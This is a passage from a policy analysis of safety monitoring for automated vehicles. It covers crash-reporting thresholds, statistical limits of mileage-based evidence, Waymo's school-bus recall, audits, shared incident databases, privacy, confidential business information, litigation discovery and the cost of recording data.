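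The draft Global Technical Regulation defined "significant" occurrences and more serious "critical" ones, and set the thresholds in an annex. A collision that put a cyclist in hospital would presumably be critical, while an event that did less harm but still raised a safety concern could be significant. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which commented on the draft in February 2026, said the thresholds included an injury needing "medical attention" and damage that led to a vehicle being towed.

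The Alliance considered these thresholds too broad, because buying a bandage at a pharmacy might count as needing medical attention, and a modern car might need a tow after minor damage to a sensor. It also doubted that vehicles could reliably detect an ambulance, which the draft used as a sign of injury. It wanted thresholds that matched those in the Standing General Order.

The objection about injuries is reasonable, because transport to hospital is easier to verify than medical attention. The objection about towing is weaker, since the Order requires a five-day report when a crash involving an ADS leads to a tow. A low threshold also has some value, because minor events are much more common than serious ones, so a pattern among them emerges sooner.

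| | Standing General Order | UN in-service monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What makers report | Crashes | Significant and critical occurrences |
| Regular reports | Monthly, only if there was a reportable crash | Periodic reports |
| Duty to find the cause | None; the company reports what it knows | The maker must investigate |
| Level 2 systems | Covered | Not covered |
| Legal position | In force | Not yet binding |

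The Order's narrower scope makes it easier to enforce, because it is usually clear whether a car hit something. A maker has more discretion in deciding whether an event was "significant", and two honest companies could decide differently.

### Why reported counts can mislead

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. A robotaxi operator usually learns of a crash almost immediately from the car's own data. A company that sells Level 2 cars may hear nothing unless the owner contacts it, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. NHTSA warns that a maker with good data connections may therefore report more crashes than one without them.

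NHTSA also does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. A hypothetical example shows how misleading the counts can be when both problems occur.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable crashes that happened | 120 | 80 |
| Share the maker learned about | 95% | 30% |
| Crashes reported | 114 | 24 |
| Miles driven | 100 million | 20 million |
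| Reported crashes per million miles | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 1.2 | 4.0 |

Maker B's cars crash more than three times as often per mile as the other maker's, but the published counts make maker B look almost five times safer. Adjusting those counts for mileage makes the two look about equal. Mileage reports would be an easy improvement, but they would not correct for crashes the company never heard about.

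Changes in the reporting thresholds can also look like changes in safety. The $1,000 rule for ADS crashes, introduced in June 2025, removed from reporting minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one, such as a bump from behind at a red light, but kept minor crashes in which the automated vehicle struck something. A fleet that drove exactly as before would then have had fewer reported crashes, but a larger share in which its own cars struck something.

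Two companies may also report the same crash, and if the reports lack enough detail to match them, the crash appears twice in the data. Under earlier versions of the Order, some companies classified Level 2 systems as ADS, or the reverse. NHTSA has been working with them to correct the records.

### How many miles without a death are enough

Even with complete reports and accurate mileage, deaths are too rare to give a quick answer. If a fleet has a constant death rate of r per mile, and its fatal crashes are independent with one death in each, the probability of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn). A rate can be ruled out at 95% confidence if this probability is no more than 5%. Because e^(−3) is about 0.05, the upper bound on the death rate after n miles without a death is about 3/n.

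Human drivers in the United States have recently been involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to this rate gives n = 3 × 100 million / 1.2, or 250 million miles. If someone dies, the fleet needs many more miles to pass the same test.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to rule out a rate above 1.2 per 100 million | Time at 2 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million | 2.4 years |
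| 1 | 395 million | 3.8 years |
| 2 | 525 million | 5.0 years |

Waymo was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A larger fleet would cover the same distance in less time.

The test is hard to pass even for a good system. A fleet as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so its chance is still only 22%. A fleet that fails the test may therefore still be safer than human drivers.

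Software updates are a bigger problem because the formula assumes a constant rate, and each release may change how the cars drive. A release that spent nine weeks on the road at Waymo's 2025 pace would cover 18 million miles. If nobody died, the upper bound would be 3/18 million, or about 17 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 14 times the human rate. A company can combine the miles from many releases, but only by assuming that no update made the cars more dangerous.

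Authorities therefore have to monitor more frequent events, such as minor collisions, hard braking and traffic violations. These events are useful for supervision as long as they are connected to serious harm. Passing a stopped school bus is a good example, because children may be crossing in front of the bus.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some of the company's cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo had designed them to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car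 would then drive past.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this event through its own field monitoring and later identified it as the first known case. In October its engineers noticed that such events had become more common and found the cause.

Evidence also came from a news report about a Waymo car in Atlanta that, on the same date of 22 September, stopped for a school bus and then drove around it near children who were getting off. It is unclear from NHTSA's file whether this was the event in Waymo's recall report. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October, citing "Media Reports" as the prompt. At that point its file contained only the incident from the news report and none from the manufacturer. NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been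 others, given how many miles the fleet was driving.

The Standing General Order had not required Waymo to report that its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. The Order covers crashes, and the cars had not hit anyone.

The school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD), had cameras on its buses. A letter from the district listed 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it that software updates were in place.

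At 1.5 violations a week, the probability of two weeks without any is e^(−3), or about 5%. Two school weeks without a violation would have been fairly strong evidence that the update was working. Five violations in less than three weeks were no sign of improvement. But Waymo was still rolling out the update until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have received it.

On 24 November Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall. On 2 December Waymo's safety board decided to conduct a recall. The next day NHTSA sent a formal request, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo reported 12 citations connected with the behaviour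 and no collisions.

### Did the fix work?

More violations followed. Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin district had documented 23 by late January, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation.

One of the violations shows how easily a supervisor could misread the numbers. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The bus's cameras recorded the violation, but on video it would look much like the earlier ones. Without a record of the question and answer, an investigator might have blamed the same software fault,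 when Waymo needed to correct something else, perhaps the assistant's training or how readily the car relies on a single answer.

Five other vehicles passed the bus during that stop. Austin had recorded thousands of such violations during the school year, and officials attributed the vast majority to human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. These totals do not show whether Waymo's cars were better or worse than people, because human drivers meet far more school buses. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it encountered. Even if the robotaxis did better, a repeated software fault would still deserve a recall, because the maker can correct it across the fleet, which nobody can do with thousands of human drivers.

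On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the manufacturer's count and the total are confidential in the agency's file. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. A query can lead to a further recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

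Violations could have become less frequent after the fix even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the query came almost a year after the fix. Suppose NHTSA had found 40 incidents in those nine weeks and 60 in the 50 weeks that followed. The weekly rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.2. If all 60 had come in the first ten of those weeks, the rate would have risen to 6 a week over that period. The public can't tell these cases apart without the dates and totals, and ideally the number of stopped buses that the cars met.

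It is already clear that the later violations were more than a few isolated remaining cases, because NHTSA considered them serious enough to reconsider the remedy. The evidence came from several sources.

| Evidence | Who held it | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| News report from Atlanta | Outsiders | Prompted the federal investigation |
| Cameras on school buses | Austin school district | Documented repeated violations, including some after the fix |
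| Field monitoring and fleet data | Waymo | Revealed an early event, the rising rate and the software cause |
| Record of remote assistance | Presumably Waymo | Revealed the wrong answer on 12 January |
| Reports under the Standing General Order | NHTSA | None required, because there was no crash |

Waymo's data were therefore essential for finding the cause, but the authority learned of the problem from outsiders' data, which also cast doubt on the remedy. Waymo's chronology doesn't give the day in October when its engineers found the fault, so it is unclear whether they found it before NHTSA began investigating. It is also impossible to know whether Waymo would have filed a recall without the agency's questions. In a city without cameras on its buses, the authority would have had to rely much more on the company.

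### Auditing the maker and inspecting the vehicles

An audit of a maker's safety management examines how the company finds and handles problems. Based on Waymo's chronology, an auditor could ask why testing before the August release did not reveal the behaviour, how soon someone reviewed the first event, and who decided that the cars could keep operating near schools while engineers prepared the fix.

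UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to show that they carry out periodic independent audits of their safety processes. These audits are internal, so they give outsiders limited assurance. UN cybersecurity rules go further and require an authority to assess the manufacturer's management system and issue a certificate valid for no more than three years.

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles, similarly asked NHTSA to consider third-party audits of safety management for automated driving. It also asked NHTSA to consider periodic audits or renewed certification in place of a single review at the start.

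The Alliance for Automotive Innovation opposes regulating internal processes in this way. It argues that federal standards should concern how a vehicle performs, that a process requirement sets no minimum level of safety, and that the outcome depends on the reviewer's judgement. In its view, bringing in a third party does not make that judgement less subjective.

Some parts of an audit can be quite objective, although the Alliance is right that a company can have excellent procedures and an unsafe car. An auditor could take violations that outsiders had recorded and check how many the maker's monitoring had also found. Suppose bus cameras recorded 19 violations in a city, the maker's system independently found 40, and 15 were on both lists. The maker caught 15 of the 19, or 79%. If its system caught the same share of all violations, the true total would be about 40 / 0.79, or 51, with 7 on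 neither list. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to miss the same events, for instance because fog obscures every camera. Even so, the comparison would give the authority a measure of under-reporting that it can't get from the maker's reports alone.

Periodic inspection of vehicles in use finds different faults. If a repairer refitted a camera 1 degree out of line, it would place a pedestrian 50 metres ahead about 90 centimetres to one side. That is enough to make someone standing on the kerb appear to be in the road, or someone in the road appear to be on the kerb. An inspector could check the sensors' alignment in addition to the electronic checks that EU rules already provide for.

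Inspection would not have found the school-bus fault, because every affected car was working as its software instructed. To catch such a fault in a vehicle test, an inspector would have to suspect a problem with stopped school buses and stage an encounter with one. Staged tests are more useful after a recall, when the authority knows what to test.

### A shared repository and public metrics

The officials who notice a problem are often local, while the fleet may operate in a dozen cities. In the same comments, AAMVA proposed a central international database of incidents involving automated vehicles, including traffic violations and driving outside the ODD. Safety authorities would report incidents as close to real time as possible, and makers would record their software updates and the reasons for them. Authorities could respond in stages, from notifying the maker to temporarily restricting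 its operations.

With such a database, an analyst could have connected the school bus reports from Atlanta and Austin without waiting for a journalist to do it. The software records might have been even more useful. An analyst who saw violations rise shortly after a release that changed the prediction method would have had a good idea of where to look, without needing the source code or the log of any individual trip.

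AAMVA also wants makers to publish safety figures for each system, including near misses, traffic violations and disengagements, along with the frequency and nature of software updates and changes to the ODD. Traffic violations are fairly easy to define, at least when police or a court have confirmed them. Near misses have no agreed definition, as the UN negotiators found. Disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving and a person takes over, can be misleading. A cautious company may have its test drivers take over at the first sign of trouble, which raises its count, so publishing a ranking would give it a reason to tell them to wait.

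The Alliance filed its comments on the draft UN regulation 20 days after AAMVA's. Its main objection to the UN reporting duties would also apply to the proposed database, though the Alliance did not address the database directly. Makers already report to NHTSA under the Standing General Order and the early warning system, which collects information such as claims about deaths and injuries. The Alliance argued that companies should not have to report the same or substantially similar information through a parallel system, because this would divert effort from safety work.

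The objection is fair for crashes. A maker that has told NHTSA about a collision should not have to fill in a second form with slightly different definitions, and inconsistent forms would also make the data worse. The objection is much weaker for events that no existing scheme covers. When NHTSA opened the school-bus investigation, its file contained no reports from the early warning system, and the Order did not apply, so a duty to report such violations would not have duplicated an existing one.

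The two positions are also easier to reconcile than they may seem. Makers could submit each event once, in a common format, and the database could pass it to every authority entitled to see it. Local officials and school districts could add their own records under the same incident number. Duplicate reports from one company waste time, but a maker's report and a bus camera's record are useful together because each may contain details missing from the other.

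## What the indicators cost in privacy, secrecy, liability and money

A shared database of incidents would help authorities find faults, but it would also put people's journeys, companies' software failures and possible court evidence in one place. Privacy advocates and carmakers make similar objections to individual logs and safety cases. How serious these objections are depends largely on what a company records, how long it keeps the data, and who can see it.

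### Journeys, passengers and bystanders

Passengers book a robotaxi through an account, so the operator can link each trip to a person. According to its privacy policy, Waymo (2025) collects pickup and drop-off locations and route details, and it keeps the trip history while the account is active. It records video in the cabin during trips, but audio only during calls with support staff or when a passenger turns on the microphones. If an employer pays for a ride, Waymo may tell the employer who travelled, when, and between which places.

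Removing names from trip logs doesn't make them anonymous. In 2013 de Montjoye and colleagues studied the mobile phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. A neighbour could recognise a passenger from a nameless log of trips from the same house to the same clinic every Tuesday.

Cabin monitoring in a Waymo car led to a police stop in San Mateo, California, in July 2026. Waymo's systems detected behaviour that triggered a safety response, and the company disabled the car and called the police, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026). The passengers were two 15-year-olds who, the police allege, had been drinking and shooting toy guns from the car. Officers treated the stop as high-risk because they had received a report of a firearm. They released the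 teenagers to their parents, and any charges would depend on the video from inside the car.

The cameras also film people who never agreed to any privacy policy. In April 2025, Los Angeles police published video from a Waymo car of a human driver hitting a pedestrian and leaving the scene, as 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* reports. The police had a warrant and wanted the public's help in finding the driver. Privacy advocates cited by Criminal Legal News warn that requests for such footage let police get around the usual restrictions on surveillance.

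Waymo rejects police requests for footage that lack a warrant, court order or similar legal backing, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant*. This safeguard is useful, but Waymo can still volunteer information, as it did in San Mateo. Outsiders also can't tell how often police ask Waymo for footage. Google reported nearly 290,000 government requests for user data in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some data in more than 80% of cases, but these figures cover all its platforms. Publishing a separate count for robotaxis would cost little.

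Some monitoring is easy to defend. In the San Mateo story, an NPR report republished by Michigan Public, the security expert Bruce Schneier compares it to a taxi driver watching passengers in the mirror. The comparison has limits, because nobody can search a driver's memory of last month's passengers. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, disputes that companies have to monitor people at all and doubts that passengers know how companies will use the data.

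A better defence of crash recorders is that they need very little of this material. Waymo's cars had not crashed in San Mateo or Los Angeles, so no crash-recording rule required the footage. A country could require an excellent crash log and still prohibit routine cabin recording.

Level 3 cars raise a harder privacy problem because the software has to check that the person on board can take over. The draft Global Technical Regulation required continuous checks that they were awake and correctly seated. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that these checks may involve tracking their gaze, and that more than 20 American states classify biometric data as sensitive. The recorder could save only the system's conclusion, such as "eyes closed", and discard the video. But the Alliance notes that glasses and poor light can cause errors in these systems. Without the video, an investigator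 couldn't tell whether the driver had been asleep or sunglasses had caused an error.

The Alliance also objects that the draft would make some of the recorder's data, including locations, available through the car's infotainment system. This might help a police officer, but it might also let a jealous partner or the next customer of a hire car see where the car has been. Showing when the system switched on and off, without the locations, would answer the officer's main question.

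### Keeping less, and what investigators lose

In January 2026 a burglar rode a Waymo to a yoga studio in San Francisco, stole some clothes and left in the same car. Police served a warrant on Waymo in April. By then the company had deleted the cabin video, and the faces in its exterior footage were blurred, according to Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026). The account details didn't lead police to the burglar either.

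Short retention protected the car's other passengers, since nobody could look through months of their trips. But a pedestrian who spent three months in hospital before contacting a lawyer might find the video gone. Police sometimes get warrants to tow robotaxis so that they don't lose footage, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *A San Francisco Burglar Escaped in a Robotaxi*. A preservation notice would be less drastic. The company would lock the relevant clip as soon as someone with a plausible claim asked, but release it only if a court ordered it to. American law already lets investigators make email providers preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order.

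Storing data only around triggering events protects privacy even better, because most footage never reaches permanent memory. The main drawback is losing evidence of incidents that happen near the car but don't involve it. A robotaxi that stored only its own collisions would have kept no record of the Los Angeles hit-and-run. It would also keep no record of its own faults unless they set off a trigger.

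Blurring faces lets a company keep footage with less risk to the people in it. Advice that the UK Government published in 2022 recommends anonymising faces at the point of collection. Crash investigators rarely need to recognise a face, but they may need to know whether a pedestrian was looking towards the car, which blurring can hide. Blurring can also make a replay unreliable, because the driving software may respond differently to the altered image. A company could avoid both problems by keeping an encrypted original and giving the key to a court, but the faces would then be recoverable, and protecting them would depend on how well the court controlled the key.

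With tiered access, each person sees only the data their task requires. A police officer might see whether the system was driving, a crash investigator might see the images around the collision, and anyone else would see only what a court allowed. But the limited data in the lower tiers can be misleading. An officer who learns only that the system was off at impact might blame the driver, when the next tier would show that the software had handed over control one second earlier.

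Access records list who opened a file, when, and on what legal basis. Keeping them removes no evidence and can help show that nobody tampered with the file. They discourage misuse only if someone outside the company and the police reviews them. Telling passengers about every search would be a stronger check, but it could alert a suspect, so the notice might have to wait until the investigation ends.

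For crashes, the best compromise is probably to store only recordings of events, keep the unblurred originals encrypted, and provide a right to demand that recordings be preserved. This would not have helped catch the burglar, but that seems acceptable because a crash recorder is meant to explain crashes.

### What rivals could learn

A single crash log gives a competitor little useful information. The Los Angeles video was labelled "Waymo Confidential Commercial Information", but it showed a street that anyone standing there could have seen. A competitor with thousands of logs, however, could work out how far away the car detects pedestrians, which junctions it avoids and how often it needs help. A planner trace would also reveal how the software weighs comfort against risk.

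A safety case reveals even more. Suppose one passage stated that the detector misses 1 in 2,000 pedestrians beyond 60 metres in heavy rain, so the car slows to 40 km/h. A competitor would learn the detector's range, roughly how much testing it took to measure the miss rate, and how the company deals with the problem. The Alliance adds that the documents would expose supplier relationships and component specifications, and that each government reviewer, testing body and independent assessor adds to the risk of a leak.

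It also wants assurance that assessors will judge a system only against the regulation, not against what they have learned from a competitor's files. This is fair if it means that assessors may not pass on a rival's method or invent a stricter standard. But an assessor who has reviewed ten systems knows which claims are implausible, and should be able to use that experience.

American law protects confidential business information (CBI), which is material a company gives to an authority on the understanding that it will not be published. To claim this protection from NHTSA, a company marks the confidential passages, supplies a redacted copy for the public, certifies that it has kept the material private, and gives its reasons. NHTSA's chief counsel rules on the claim. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, a company resisting a freedom of information request has usually needed to show only that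 it keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It generally no longer has to show that publication would cause it substantial competitive harm.

Companies can therefore withhold material whose publication would do them little damage. In 2025 Tesla claimed confidentiality for the narratives of its robotaxi crashes in Austin, while Waymo generally let NHTSA publish Waymo's narratives. Waymo's business evidently survived their publication, so a short account of a collision is unlikely to be a valuable secret.

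Redaction defeats public scrutiny when it removes the information needed to connect events or calculate a rate. For example, a company might report seven crashes but withhold the software versions. If five of the crashes involved a release that accounted for only 10% of the fleet's miles, that release had more than 20 times as many crashes per mile as the other releases combined, but the public would see seven unrelated events.

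Replacing each version number with a random code would solve most of the problem. Every crash on one release would carry the same code, so researchers could group them without learning what the release contained. The company would also have to publish mileage for each code. It could replace supplier names with codes too, so that researchers could see a series of failures in one component without learning who made it.

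The UK Government's advisers proposed that companies publish a summary of their safety case and give regulators the full document. In the rain example, the summary might state that the car slows in heavy rain and that an assessor has checked the speed limit. A reader could hold the company to that promise but couldn't check whether 40 km/h was slow enough. They would have to rely on the assessor for that, so the assessor's name and qualifications should be public.

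### Civil discovery

In American lawsuits, discovery lets each side make the other hand over relevant documents before trial. In February 2026 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that safety cases, management records, occurrence reports and recorder data would together create an extensive body of evidence against carmakers. It warned of an "unprecedented legal burden" that manufacturers in most other countries would not face.

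The argument rests partly on the wording of the draft UN rules, which required that an automated driving system's behaviour "shall not cause collisions" and that it comply with traffic rules. No real system can meet these requirements every time. After a crash, a claimant's lawyer could cite the absolute requirement as the standard and use the log to show that the car fell short of it. If an engineer had predicted this kind of failure in the safety case, the lawyer could cite that too, and a jury could take a careful hazard analysis as an admission of fault.

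Companies might write less down if their safety documents can be used against them in court. An engineer may leave out a doubtful test result or discuss it only by phone, and the assessor then receives a weaker safety case. The Alliance therefore asks for rules on how compliance or non-compliance would affect liability, and for protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions in court.

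The absolute wording is a problem, and the Alliance's proposal to replace it with a standard of unreasonable risk would remove much of it. The rest of the argument is less convincing. Sidley expects the United States not to adopt the UN regulation, in which case these documents would not become compulsory there. Courts can already restrict who sees trade secrets during a lawsuit. To avoid discouraging repairs, federal rules of evidence also generally stop a claimant from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the product was defective. And a company that identified a hazard, tested a remedy and recorded its reasons has a better defence than one that kept no records.

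Under federal law, meeting a federal vehicle safety standard does not exempt a carmaker from liability at common law. A carmaker that follows every rule could therefore still have to pay damages, although evidence of compliance may help its case.

### What aviation protects

Aviation is the usual model for learning from accidents without assigning blame. US law prohibits the NTSB from publishing cockpit voice recordings, although it may release relevant parts of the transcript. A claimant generally can't obtain the recording through discovery. A judge can allow it after listening to the recording in private, if the public transcript isn't enough for a fair trial, but must then limit who hears it. The NTSB's accident reports are inadmissible in lawsuits for damages, but litigants can use its investigators' factual findings.

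These restrictions mainly protect pilots, who are recorded at work and whose last words could otherwise be broadcast. A robotaxi has no crew in the cabin, and its log is more like an aircraft's flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and altitude. The special protection for cockpit voices and images does not cover those measurements, so the comparison with aviation gives carmakers little support for keeping vehicle data from a court. It is more persuasive for conversations with remote assistants, who are also constantly recorded at work.

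Keeping logs out of court entirely would deprive victims of important evidence. Log entries can show who is liable, according to Chen and Hynd, and a passenger wrongly accused of driving might have no proof without them. Under such a rule, the jury in the Benavides case would not have seen the recovered data that the plaintiffs used against Tesla.

Regulators would lose evidence too. In a 2026 information request, NHTSA asked Waymo for separate totals of lawsuits, claims made before any lawsuit, and police citations. Claimants' lawyers sometimes find faults that an agency has missed, but only if they can get the documents.

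A narrower rule could separate facts from analysis. Logs, images, software versions and test results would remain available to claimants. Their lawyers could read a company's written speculation about hazards but could not present it to the jury as an admission that the car was defective. This protection would end if the company had confirmed a fault and kept operating without reducing the risk.

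Even this would cost some victims money, because punitive damages often depend on what a company knew, and the two sides would dispute whether it had known or only speculated. It might be better to make compensation depend less on proving fault. In Britain, the insurer generally has to compensate people injured by an insured self-driving car first, and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The insurer still needs the records, but it can afford experts and a long dispute, and the injured person does not have to wait for the outcome.

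### What recording costs

Reliable cost figures are scarce. According to the Alliance, the preamble to the draft Global Technical Regulation acknowledges a lack of quantitative cost data. The Alliance calls this a significant gap but offers no figures of its own. In 2012, NHTSA estimated that adding an ordinary event data recorder would cost about $20 a vehicle. A recorder that also saves images will cost more, although memory is probably a small part of the difference, since a hundred 14-second clips of 35 megabytes each fit into 3.5 gigabytes.

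European suppliers welcomed the new rules in June 2026, but CLEPA's *Shaping the standard* argues that requiring makers to retain excessive or non-essential data would raise cloud storage costs, overcomplicate vehicle designs and delay compliance. CLEPA's members hope to sell data management equipment for these vehicles, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the burden, though they would bear some of it.

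Whether cloud storage is expensive depends almost entirely on whether cars record all the time. Waymo expected to exceed a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). A hypothetical fleet of that size can serve as an example, with these assumptions:

- Each ride takes 15 minutes, plus 15 minutes of empty driving, which makes 26 million hours of driving a year.
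- Each camera produces 5 megabits a second after compression. The crash recorder uses four cameras.
- The full set of sensors has 29 cameras, and the lidar and radar add 55 megabits a second, for a total of 200.
- A triggering event occurs once in 1,000 hours, and the recorder saves 14 seconds.
- The company keeps all data for a year, at $20 per terabyte per month. This is close to the usual list price for standard cloud storage.

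| | Events only, four cameras | Continuous, four cameras | Continuous, all sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time recorded in a year | 101 hours | 26 million hours | 26 million hours |
| Data in a year | 0.9 terabytes | 234,000 terabytes | 2.34 million terabytes |
| Annual storage cost | About $220 | $56 million | $562 million |
| Storage cost per ride | Less than 0.001 cents | $1.08 | $10.80 |

With the same four cameras, continuous recording takes about 257,000 times as much storage as event-only recording. The assumptions could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. Even if a badly chosen trigger fired once an hour, event storage would cost only about $220,000 a year, or less than half a cent a ride. Shorter retention saves much more when recording is continuous. Keeping the data for 30 days instead of a year would reduce the cost of continuous storage from $56 million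 to $4.6 million.

Transfer costs follow the same pattern. If mobile data cost $1 a gigabyte, sending one event clip would cost 3.5 cents, while sending continuous video from four cameras would cost $9 for every hour of driving. An operator that wanted continuous data would have its cars upload it at a depot, but then if a car burned, all the data recorded since its last visit would be lost.

CLEPA's warning about cloud costs is therefore a weak objection to the images that the UN rules require, though it would be a strong one to compulsory continuous recording. The warning about vehicle design is more serious. In a car with cameras from one supplier and a recorder from another, engineers have to send synchronised video to a device that can survive a crash and test that it works when the power fails, and storage costs don't include this work.

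Some of the most useful data take up almost no space. In September 2026 Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute supported recording yaw rate, which is how fast a car rotates about its vertical axis, at least 10 times a second. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, this would reduce uncertainty about timing from 500 to 100 milliseconds and help investigators reconstruct a loss of control. At two bytes a sample, five seconds of data would take 100 bytes instead of 20 at 2 samples a second. Regulators should therefore ask what each data item adds to an investigation and what it costs to engineer, since its size is often a poor guide to either.

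A regulator without good cost data can still estimate how many deaths recorders would have to prevent to justify their cost. If a recorder cost $50, fitting a million cars would cost $50 million. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13.7 million in 2024, so the recorders would pay for themselves if lessons from their data prevented four deaths over the cars' lifetimes. That seems achievable for a fleet that shares the same software, but the calculation leaves out the cost of safety cases and audits, which could well be larger.

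### Small firms

Documents and audits cost about the same whether a company builds a thousand vehicles or a million. If a compliance programme cost $10 million, it would add $10 to each of a million cars but $10,000 to each of a thousand driverless shuttles. The Alliance warns that the burden could fall disproportionately on smaller manufacturers and new entrants, and that companies would have to rewrite existing safety work to fit the new structure. It asks for a phased introduction, with a transition period for systems already in development or use.

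Phasing in the paperwork is reasonable, but exempting small firms from recording would be a mistake. A fleet of 50 vehicles drives too few miles for its crash rate to be a good measure of safety, so each log matters more. Authorities could reduce the burden by accepting audits from other countries and publishing free software that reads the standard file format. Small firms could also buy an approved recorder from a supplier, as they already do with brakes and airbags. They would still have to connect it to their own driving system and test the result.

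### Designing around a threshold

A trigger threshold can also affect how companies design their vehicles. If a future rule required a car to save data whenever the time to collision fell below one second, a maker could trigger fewer recordings by programming its cars to keep a larger distance, which would be a real improvement. It could also trigger fewer by averaging the time to collision over half a second. If the time to collision were 0.9 seconds for a fifth of a second and 1.3 seconds for the next three tenths, the average would be 1.14 seconds and the car would save nothing. The maker could plausibly explain that it was filtering out sensor noise.

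Companies can exploit definitions in a similar way. A fallback that the system starts by itself is a trigger, so a maker might classify a roadside stop as an ordinary manoeuvre instead. A company that estimates repair costs has a reason to put a minor crash at $980 when the reporting threshold is $1,000.

The moment a system switches off can also affect whether a crash has to be reported. In 2022 NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles, and found that Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact on average. This doesn't prove that Tesla was trying to avoid blame, since a system may switch off because it can no longer handle the situation. The US reporting order covers crashes in which the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A rule that covered only systems still running at impact would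 have missed many such crashes.

Regulators can make a threshold harder to avoid by also defining how the figure is calculated, and by using several triggers that are difficult to avoid together. They can also look for an unnatural cluster of events that just miss the threshold. If a company reported 5 crashes with damage between $1,000 and $1,100 but its repair records contained 35 between $900 and $1,000, an auditor would have good reason to check the damage estimates.

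To find a cluster below a recorder's trigger, the authority needs data that the trigger did not select. Cars could save a random 14-second sample once every 100 hours of driving, which would produce 260,000 samples a year in the hypothetical fleet. With images, these samples would take up 9.1 terabytes and cost about $2,200 a year to store, but they would show many people unconnected with any incident. Saving only speeds, distances and detected objects would avoid most of that intrusion and still let an auditor recalculate the time to collision. These records would not reveal a pedestrian whom the car had failed to detect, so the authority would need staged tests or outside cameras to find such failures.
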